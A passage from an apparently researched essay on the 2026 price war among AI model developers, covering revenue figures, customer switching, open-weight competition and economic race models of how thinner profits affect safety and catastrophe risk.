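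The lag can matter less commercially even if it stays the same length. A customer who needs invoices sorted gains nothing from a better model once a cheap one sorts them correctly. Woolf dates the boom in coding agents to November 2025, so a follower six months behind would have reached that level around May 2026. This is a rough inference, but it fits the timing of the price war. It also fits what companies told reporters that autumn: most of their tasks did not need the most advanced model, and they were sending more of them to open-weight models from China.

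Rankings by use exaggerate the shift, though. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported in September that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had reached first place on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, after its use rose 172 percent in a week. OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process. In one August week Luna came third and Opus 5 ninth, but a token on Opus 5 cost more than 20 times as much as one on Luna, so Opus 5 may well have brought in more money.

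### How easily customers move

Switching models often takes one setting in a coding tool or one line in a program, and customers did switch in 2026. 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story, cites OpenRouter's analysis of about 120,000 businesses that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two companies fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. David Zhu, who runs the sales-software startup Reevo, said his company was moving from Anthropic to OpenAI to save money and to depend less on any one developer, but added that this preference might change again.

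The shift looks much smaller in the companies' total sales. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $18.3 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, and Anthropic's share was 63 percent both times. OpenAI's total includes a large consumer business, which may hide some switching by business customers. Still, OpenRouter's customers are mainly AI startups that chose a service designed to make switching easy, and they are likely to switch sooner than a bank or an insurer. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that its customers from a year earlier, including those who have since left, now spend about nine times as much in total.

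Price was only one reason customers left Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the company's difficult summer mostly on its models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable came with unpopular rules on data retention, and Astra was impressive. Customers who leave for a better model don't treat the models as interchangeable, so a company can still earn more by being ahead. Anthropic's sales grew 144 percent in the second quarter, when its coding tool was so popular that the company kept running short of computing power. Growth fell to 47 percent in the third quarter, when OpenAI had caught up, so the large benefit of leading lasted a few months.

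Some Claude users also complained about the safety restrictions on Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. It is unknown how many left because of the restrictions, but they could all have switched to another company's model.

### Revenue and profit

The third quarter of 2026 is the first in which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's results overlap with the price war. OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it told investors, and Anthropic's come from its share prospectus.

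| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

The figures for revenue growth and losses come from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. "Adjusted" means the companies leave out some costs, above all share-based pay. Including it would add another $2.6 billion to OpenAI's third-quarter loss, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's president said its enterprise business doubled in the quarter and now brings in more than half of revenue.

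Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter under standard accounting rules and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation, which is mainly about costs rather than the price war. Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, at much higher rates than it pays under long contracts, and $2 billion on a programme that matches employees' donations.

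Lower prices had a surprisingly small effect on Anthropic's revenue. Price reductions and contractual discounts cut it by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to the filing cited by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is a little over 3 percent of what Anthropic would otherwise have earned. Meanwhile, spending on computing rose from 48 percent of revenue to 58 percent.

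These figures look stronger because most of the effect of lower prices will appear in the fourth quarter. The third quarter ended on September 30, eight days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and a month after it cut the cached rate on Fable. If every price fell by 40 percent, customers would have to buy two-thirds more to keep revenue level, and Anthropic would have to pay for the computing power to serve them. Without that extra usage, such a cut would have reduced third-quarter revenue by $6.8 billion, nearly three times the adjusted profit. So far, usage has grown fast enough to offset lower prices. Mills cites research by Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that lower prices were increasing total spending on AI.

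Neither company's gross profit margin is clear from these figures, because spending on computing covers research as well as customers' requests. Before the filing, the data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's margin at about 44 percent for the second quarter. Established business-software companies usually have margins of 75 percent or more. PitchBook also calculated that a margin below 35 percent would erase at least 70 percent of its estimate of Anthropic's fair value. Investors who paid a price that assumes a high margin may be less patient if it shrinks.

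Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor profile, reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss of $1.26 billion for the period. Not all of those terms concern safety. Even so, a developer near break-even pays far more for strict enforcement than its number of enforcement staff would suggest, because it also loses the revenue from those customers.

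### What the clouds get

*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic records its sales through the cloud providers' marketplaces gross, counting everything the customer pays as revenue and the marketplace's share as a cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a business buys $100 worth of Claude through a cloud provider's marketplace and the provider keeps $15. Anthropic then spends $50 renting computing power from the same provider. The provider has received $65, and Anthropic has $35 left for research, staff and safety. Anthropic's profit margin before those costs is 35 percent if it records the full $100 as revenue, or 41 percent if it records only the $85 it received. Comparing two developers' margins can therefore mislead if the developers record such sales differently.

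Cloud providers also earn money as shareholders. Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic stake than from its advertising business. That income came from a rise in the stake's value, which could reverse. Anthropic's contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and let Google make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Such a target matters for safety because a developer that delays a release may miss it and lose investment meant to cover its losses. Microsoft has similar roles at OpenAI. It held about 27 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, and press reports that year put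 its share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 percent.

An open-weight model needs no such agreement, and whoever hosts it keeps all the money unless the licence requires a payment. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which requires only that users keep a copyright notice. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use its Llama models. The American host Fireworks sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 on US servers and promises not to keep customers' data, which removes one of the main objections to using a Chinese model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi.

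### Compared with open software

AI models differ from open software in more than who may sell them.

| | Redis or Elasticsearch | Open-weight model | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sell it | Anyone, for versions under the old licence | Anyone with the hardware, within the licence | The developer and the cloud providers it signs with |
| How long an old copy stays useful | Years | Months for demanding work, longer for simple tasks | Nobody outside has a copy |
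| Cost of serving a customer | Low | High, since every answer takes computing power | High, for the same reason |
| Is the cloud provider also a developer? | Only after it forks the project | Often | Often, and sometimes a shareholder too |
| What makes leaving difficult | The customer's stored data | Very little | Very little, unless the customer uses the developer's own products |

Because Anthropic owns Claude outright, Amazon would have to send its customers to another model if the two companies fell out.

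Models become outdated quickly, which also favours their developers. OpenSearch still has users because a search engine that worked well in 2021 works well now. But a copy of the best model from early 2025 would be nearly worthless for the coding work that now brings in most of the money, and updating it would require another expensive training run. Volunteers can fix a database by editing a few lines at a time, but nobody can improve a model's billions of parameters that way. Fast ageing hurts developers too, because they have only a few months to earn back what they spent on each model.

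Downloading Kimi K3 is free, but running it is expensive. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than any single AI chip holds, so a host needs many expensive chips working together to answer even one question. Free parameters save the host the cost of training, just as free code saved Amazon the cost of developing Redis, but the model costs much more to run than Redis does. That running cost limits how far competition from open-weight models can push down closed developers' prices.

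The cloud provider's position is the least like the earlier cases. Amazon had no stake in Redis and lost nothing when it undercut the company. Google sells Claude next to its own Gemini models, and each sale of Claude may take a customer from Gemini. That gives Google a reason to compete with Anthropic, but it also owns part of the company and rents computers to it, so ruining Anthropic would cost Google money.

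The only clear disadvantage for AI developers is that their customers can switch more easily. A company that leaves Elasticsearch has to move its data and rebuild whatever depends on it, while one that leaves Claude for GPT may only have to retest its prompts.

### Can developers escape into applications?

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, make the best case that selling access to models is a bad business and that the developers will get out of it. They start from the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics. Suppose two developers have equally good models, each costs $4 per million tokens to serve, and customers buy whichever is cheaper. If one charges $10, the other can take every customer by charging $9.90. The first then goes to $9.80, and so on down to $4, where neither has any reason to cut further. At that price, each developer covers the cost of serving but recovers nothing it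 spent on training.

Real markets usually avoid this result because products differ or customers find it hard to switch. Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI models have less of this protection than most products. Several developers are at the frontier, they have similar costs, they can sell anywhere, and they can't agree to keep prices high because cheaper models are close behind. With railways and telephone companies, customers in some places had only one supplier.

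The paradox also requires that either seller be able to serve the whole market at once, which neither could in 2026. A developer that is short of computing power gains little by undercutting its rival, because it can't serve the customers it would attract. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expects this shortage to keep gross profit margins high. Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage is temporary. Anthropic's $5 billion of expensive short-term computing shows that the shortage had not ended by September and that the firms renting out the computers were collecting much of the benefit.

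The two also estimate total investment in AI infrastructure at $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. At a net profit margin of 5 percent, recovering it within five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy. This calculation is too pessimistic because it counts the cost of computers twice. Net profit is what remains after a company has paid for them. But thin profits on huge sales would still leave little for the next generation of models.

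Their proposed way out is to sell products built on the models. A chatbot that remembers a team's projects, stores its documents and runs its routines is much harder to replace than a bare model. Employees also get used to a tool, or attached to it. OpenAI brought back its GPT-4o model in 2025 after users protested its removal. Buyers who can't easily judge the quality of the work, as with legal advice, may stay with a name they trust even when a rival is cheaper. The extreme case is an AI "worker" that belongs to every team in a company and has learned how everything gets done. Anthropic released a product like this, Claude Tag, in June 2026.

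Both companies are moving in this direction. OpenAI has long earned more from ChatGPT than from selling access to its models. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, told Big Technology in May that products play a much bigger role for the company than a year earlier.

Contracts still do little to lock in Anthropic's customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based charges, and that many customers can reduce their spending or leave with little or no notice. Charging by use doesn't prove that customers find it easy to leave, because Anthropic also charges for Claude Code that way. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, although lock-in is meant to help it avoid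 lowering prices. By the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic sells in a single quarter. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing.

Moving into applications also makes model developers compete with their own customers. After Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a *Forbes* report cited by Sacra. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so it would lose substantial income if several of them left. In office software it faces Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to products that companies already pay for. The records an AI worker would need are usually stored in systems owned by SAP, Salesforce and others, which have no reason to share them. The economists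 Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect the profits to go to hardware suppliers and to the firms that fit AI into businesses, with little left for the model developers in between.

The developers will probably escape commoditization in part. Their coding tools already give them a direct relationship with users, and sales of these tools are growing too fast for customers to regard them as worthless extras. There is much less evidence that the developers can keep those users when a rival's model is better, and what happened in the summer of 2026 is some evidence that they can't.

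### Which layer is a commodity?

The computing layer is not a commodity yet. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, kept $31.9 billion of its $57 billion in revenue as net profit in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Amazon's cloud business had an operating profit margin of about 35 percent in the third quarter of 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic has since promised to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Gavin Baker, an investor, argued in July that lower profit margins on models are good for every other part of the industry, since cheaper models increase demand for chips and power. A price war among developers can last a long time when their main suppliers are also their investors and profit from the extra use.

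Ability that was at the frontier about six months ago is now close to being a commodity, with many sellers, easy switching and prices that OpenAI sets taking DeepSeek into account. The newest ability still sells at a premium, but only briefly. In September both leading companies charged $10 and $50 for their flagships, and customers paid, but in both cases the developer's own cheaper model ended the premium within a month. A developer therefore has to keep releasing better models to earn the premium again, and each week of testing takes up one of the few weeks when a new model is worth the most.

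## Race models: what happens to speed when the prize shrinks

Since 1962, economists have studied how the size of the prize affects innovation. That year, Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already had.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) applied the idea to pairs of rivals. In the model, two firms are either level or one step apart, and fiercer competition cuts their profits when they are level. The profit figures below are invented.

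| | Leader | Each firm when level | Laggard | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild competition | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Price war between equals | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Price war that also hits the leader | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

When evenly matched firms compete harder on price, each has more reason to pull ahead, and a firm that has fallen behind has less reason to catch up with them. Aghion and colleagues predicted that innovation would first rise with competition and then fall, and they found this inverted U in the patents of British firms from 1973 to 1994. Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American firms, so the shape of the curve remains unsettled.

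The arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on the curve. If being level with a rival is worth almost nothing, the race intensifies. Thin profits slow a firm that is level with its rival only when the leader's profits are thin too. The market in September 2026 looked like a short-lived version of the table's middle row.

Innovation models of this kind leave out the risk of disaster. A firm compares its gain with the cost of research, and that cost stays the same when profits fall, so halving every profit in the table would slow research. Lower profits may not have this effect when the main downside of hurrying is a risk of catastrophe.

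### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known race model that includes a catastrophe. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* calls *e* enmity, but it can equally represent money, since it measures how much worse losing is than winning.

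If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With three teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is two in three. Halving *e* doubles safety and cuts the chance of disaster to one in three. Doubling the number of teams to six then raises it back to two in three.

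Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities and their own. This is a reason to doubt that published benchmark scores will calm the race.

A windfall clause is a developer's promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profit. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the game. Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so teams choose more safety. They also found that joining benefits firms in a wide range of scenarios, and that firms join more often when the competition is more dangerous.

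Falling prices also share out the prize, by passing money to customers, and nobody has to promise anything. But a price war takes money from the losers as well, which makes a large difference. If a winner earns *W* and each loser earns *L*, then *e* is (*W* − *L*)/*W*, the gap between them as a fraction of the winner's earnings. The next table applies this formula to invented profits, again for three teams and μ = 1, on the assumption that the winner gives its money to causes no team cares about.

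| | Winner earns | Each loser earns | *e* | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Winner gives away 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Price war takes 60% from everyone | 40 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Price war also ruins the losers | 40 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 67% |

The winner ends up with 40 in each of the last three rows, but the chance of disaster ranges from 33 to 67 percent. A smaller prize improves safety in this game only if it shrinks faster than the losers' payoff.

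### A formula for the pressure to hurry

The economist Li Gan models the same trade-off month by month in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Competing labs start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race toward one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's winnings. Delay gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. In Gan's baseline, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces risk.

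| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *r* | Monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values the same payoff when it comes a month later | 0.25% |
| *B* | What each surviving lab's business is worth at the end, whether or not it wins | 1 |
| Π | The prize, which only the winner gets on top of *B* | 3 |
| π | The prize's share of everything the labs stand to get, Π/(Π + *NB*) | 0.5 |
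| κ | Roughly how much each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival | 7.5% |
| *V* | How much cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes one more month | Depends on speed |

Cumulative hazard is the monthly danger added up over the whole race. When it is small, it is close to the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose one of *N* evenly matched labs considers arriving a month sooner. The head start raises its chance of winning from 1/*N* by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*², which raises its expected prize money by Πκ(*N* − 1)/*N*². The lab already expects to receive Π/*N* + *B*, or (Π + *NB*)/*N*. Dividing the gain by this amount gives the proportional increase in its expected winnings, κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Getting paid a month earlier adds another *r*. In the baseline the total is 0.25 + 2.5, or 2.75 percent.

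Against this, the lab counts the extra danger. Its own work accounts for one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so a month of hurry costs it *V*/*N* of its expected winnings. It prefers to take the extra month when

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

and multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard that would persuade a racing lab to accept another month of delay. A rule that bound every lab would lower the hurdle to *r*, or 0.25 percent, because one of the labs wins the prize however slowly they all go, and together they bear the whole hazard.

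| | *N* | Π | *B* | π | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 8.25% |
| Prize halved | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 33% | 5.75% |
| Prize and *B* both halved | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 8.25% |
| Prize halved, two more labs | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 23% | 8.2% |
| *B* halved, prize unchanged | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 67% | 10.75% |

The baseline row is Gan's own case, and the other rows are new calculations with the same formula and the same values of *r* and κ.

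Halving the prize alone lowers the hurdle by almost a third, which could matter a great deal. Gan calculates that with two labs, where the hurdle is 5.0 percent, research takes up 11 percent of computing power instead of 50 percent. The race lasts about 28 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent instead of 75 percent. A hurdle of 5.75 percent would give slightly worse results.

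Two extra labs cancel nearly all of the benefit. Even this calculation may understate the harm from crowding, because it assumes that each newcomer brings a business worth *B* of its own. If five labs had to share what three labs' businesses were worth before, the hurdle would be 11.25 percent. In the other direction, the formula assumes that adding labs doesn't make the industry more dangerous at a given speed, so each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the hazard as labs are added. With a fixed amount of danger per lab, the five-lab hurdle would be only about 4.9 percent, but there would be five sources of danger instead of three. When Gan made that change with the prize at its original size, total risk still rose with every lab added, up to five.

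The price war between equally matched labs appears again in the last row. It doesn't change the value of winning the race, but it lowers the value of every other outcome, so labs hurry more.

### Why equal shrinkage cancels

Halving the prize and *B* together has no effect because it halves both the lab's gain from hurrying and its loss from a catastrophe. A month's head start still raises the lab's expected winnings by 2.75 percent, and a catastrophe still destroys all of them. In the innovation models, by contrast, halving all profits slowed firms down because the cost of research was a fixed sum.

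People who run AI companies presumably also want to stay alive. Suppose a lab's leaders value survival at 2, in the same units as *B*, whatever happens to profits. In the baseline each lab expects winnings of 2, so profit makes up half of what they could lose, and the hurdle drops from 8.25 percent to about 4.1 percent. If profits then halve, expected winnings are 1 of the 3 they could lose, and the hurdle drops to 2.75 percent. So a general fall in profits slows a lab whose leaders care about something besides money, and the effect is larger when they care more.

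This works only if the leaders believe that their own delay makes a catastrophe less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which every player suffers the catastrophe no matter who deploys first. Because the loss is the same in every payoff, it doesn't affect the decision about when to deploy, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. A lab leader who says "someone else will build it anyway" is in effect describing that model. In Gan's model, one lab of three can remove a third of the danger that a common delay would remove, which is modest but enough for survival to affect the lab's decision.

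The calibration is open to some doubt. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put exactly half of their computing power into research. That choice fixes only the product of κ and π, so we can't tell from the figures whether labs hurry because the prize is large or because a short lead is enough to win it.

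How much the prize matters also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest for the prize lowers the probability to 12 percent. At 25 percent, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. Below about 12 percent, discounting and their small share of the hazard would be enough to make the labs put more than half of their computing power into research, even with no prize for speed. Shrinking the prize would therefore do little to slow labs that think the danger is slight, and those may be the labs we would most want to slow.

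The reduction also has to apply to every lab. When Gan slows only one of the three labs to the pace of a common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent. Risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three. A voluntary accord that sets no limit on speed, like the one the White House announced in September 2026, does not lower the pace a lab must match to compete.

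### Publishing everything at once

In the purest form of commoditization, no lab could get ahead. Gan examines this case by supposing that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from one shared frontier. A lab's research then brings every lab's arrival forward equally, and the contest disappears. Because the same research moves everyone, the lab also bears the full danger its work adds, in proportion to what it gains. The hurdle falls from 8.25 percent to *r*, which is 0.25 percent, as it does under a common rule. The race takes 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent.

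This is the strongest formal support for the prize effect, but it depends on a very demanding assumption. A delay in publishing restores part of the contest. With κ at 7.5 percent, a lab six months ahead of two evenly matched rivals would have a 44 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if it had no lead. Closed models had roughly a six-month lead over open-weight ones in August 2026. A developer can also keep its best methods private while releasing a model's parameters, which show what training produced but not how to repeat it. Gan adds that published findings reach foreign rivals, an effect the race model leaves out.

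Involuntary copying is weaker still. A follower that distils a leader's model gets closer to the frontier but doesn't help the leader move forward. The leader's work takes months to reach others, and in that time the leader can sell something better. This looks more like a smaller prize with more competitors than like a shared frontier, and in the table above the effects of a smaller prize and more competitors roughly cancelled.

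### Thin profits can carry a race further

In Gan's model the labs always reach the finish unless a catastrophe comes first, but real developers can also stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends on how far the leader has gone and ends when the leader stops, after which both firms keep earning from what they have built. While the two are level, a firm wants to continue as long as the proportional increase in its profit is greater than the risk of catastrophe. If another month of progress would raise profit by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent risk of losing everything, the firm continues, regardless of how large its profit is.

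A rich firm may therefore stop sooner than a poor one. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms sell the same product, and each advance in technology lowers their costs. If the product initially costs 1 to make and customers will pay at most 5, the firms begin with a gross profit margin of 57 percent and advance the technology to a level of at most 0.59. If customers will pay at most 3, the same formula gives an initial margin of 40 percent and a maximum level of 1.10, which is almost twice as high. Each cost saving is a larger proportional improvement for firms that earn little, and they have less to lose by continuing, which is another form of the stake effect.

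The size of this result depends on the example's assumption that progress only lowers costs, and by a fixed percentage. A shrinking market also differs from a price war. Still, the result is a direct counterexample to the claim that lower profits must slow a race.

Easy switching makes things worse in another example, where firms divide a market according to the quality of their technologies. For each unit of progress, the total to be won grows by 30 percent and the hazard, which starts at 0.2, grows by 40 percent. If customers ignore quality differences and split evenly, the ceiling is about 1.0. If the odds of winning a customer rise with a firm's lead at a rate of 1, the ceiling is about 3.5, and at a rate of 2 it is 4.7.

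All these ceilings assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If firms find out slowly enough, both may race forever, even though each would have stopped if it had known the other would follow. If the firms distrust each other so much that each thinks the other will probably never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" means that both firms wait for safety knowledge to catch up and then advance alongside it.

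The outcome depends on the hazard of racing. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing from a level start. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, both pacing and mutual racing are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

| | α | β | Pacing possible above | Racing breaks down above |
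|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All profits halved | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Better models add less profit | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Rivals' progress hurts more | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

These values are illustrative, with *g* at one half. Halving all profits has no effect here either, because the factor cancels. The other two changes can both result from commoditization, and both make pacing easier. At a hazard of 0.4, pacing is impossible at first but becomes possible after either change. In the last row, each firm's progress mostly takes profits from the other, so racing together gains them little and they have less to give up by slowing down together. But racing also remains an equilibrium, so two suspicious companies may not reach the better outcome.

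In the paper, pacing is harder to sustain when firms keep new models secret for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. The range in which both firms always race gets smaller if they count losses to society as well as their own profits, which agrees with the survival calculation above.

### More firms, fewer resources

Commoditization can change the number of developers and the resources each of them has, and the two changes interact. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. The crowding effect appears in this model too, since splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the AI that eventually arrives more dangerous.

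They also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms still race above that number. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

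Extra resources for each firm always speed up AI's expected arrival, but their effect on risk reverses at this critical number of firms. Below it, more resources lower the risk because developers can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but above it they raise the risk. So if falling profits left three well-resourced developers with less computing power, the eventual AI would probably be more dangerous, while the same loss among many developers could make it safer. Commoditization tends to bring in competitors and reduce resources at the same time. Its effect depends on the order, since losing resources does harm if it happens before the new competitors arrive but may do some good if it happens afterward.

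Economists don't agree that more competitors must mean more recklessness. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analysed a game in which players push an unsafe activity toward an unknown threshold, and crossing it would threaten them all. The main danger comes from adding a second competitor, and further players reduce recklessness. All players end up at the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. A price war that discouraged every developer except the most reckless one would therefore change little in this game. The 2026 model, which splits a fixed pool of computing power, seems closer to an industry that is short of chips, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat the crowding effect as a law.

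### Being first to release

The models so far are about how fast developers build, while *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is about when they release. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it for one period and release it later if the test finds nothing wrong. If a firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

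In an example with invented numbers, two firms each have a product with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. Either both products have the same flaw or neither does, and testing always finds it. A safe product earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 9.5. Releasing now has an expected value of 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, so the two firms together would do best to wait. Each firm's own choice depends on how much of the market the first to release would keep.

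| Share the first firm keeps | Expected gain from getting in first | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.090 | Both release untested products |
| 55% | 0.045 | Both release or both wait, depending on what each expects |
| 52% | 0.018 | Both wait and test |

In the middle row, each firm prefers that both wait. But if it expects its rival to release, it releases too, because sharing the market also halves the initial loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

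On this account, easy switching makes early release less attractive because it weakens the first firm's hold on the market. It had the opposite effect in *Racing to Ruin* because a lead there consisted of something different. Easy switching rewards a firm for having the better product and penalizes one that was merely first with an equal product. Anthropic's loss of customers in the summer of 2026 fits this description.

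Distillation and common training methods make commoditized models more alike, which also works against safety. Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom is more likely when two firms' technologies are similar. Similar products are more likely to both be safe, so the firms are more likely to end up sharing a market in which being first is an advantage.

In an extension of the model, competition reduces the profit on each customer. Each firm then gains less from releasing early, so there are fewer early releases overall, which is what matters for safety. The conditions that produce a race to the bottom still become broader when products are moderately risky and being first is valuable. This happens because the firms' joint gain from early release falls faster than each firm's own gain, so more of the early releases that still happen count as excessive. The cancellation seen earlier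 doesn't occur here because a firm's liability for an unsafe product is a fixed sum that doesn't fall with its profits.

### Labs that can run out of money

None of these models includes a developer that could go bankrupt. Gan's labs receive nothing until the end of the race and never have to cover expenses. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, development is free, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the firms' resources don't depend on what they earn.

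Gan's formula gives a rough idea of what bankruptcy would do. If each lab had a 2 percent chance every month of running out of money before the finish, it would value a later arrival less, as if *r* had risen from 0.25 to 2.25 percent. The hurdle would rise from 8.25 to 14.25 percent. But if one of the three labs failed and nobody replaced it, the hurdle for the other two would fall to 5.0 percent. A price war could therefore be more dangerous before a lab fails than afterward. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a lab short of money has to slow down because it can't pay for computers.

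These models also leave out investors, who could speed up the race or slow it down. An investor who will fund only the leader makes the prize larger than customers' spending alone would, because winning this year also pays for next year's training. An investor with equal shares in two rival labs gains nothing when one takes the prize from the other, and has some reason to prefer that both slow down. Google owns shares in Anthropic and also competes with it, so its incentives are mixed.

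Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing power, so the model can't show whether lower profits would reduce safety spending. This is its most serious gap for the question of profit margins. The nearest substitute is a check in which safety research produces a quarter less knowledge. Racing labs then put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 89 percent. In this model, a price war that cut what labs learn about safety by a quarter could therefore make catastrophe considerably more likely, even if it also made the prize smaller.

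## Models of safety effort: what happens to precautions when profits thin

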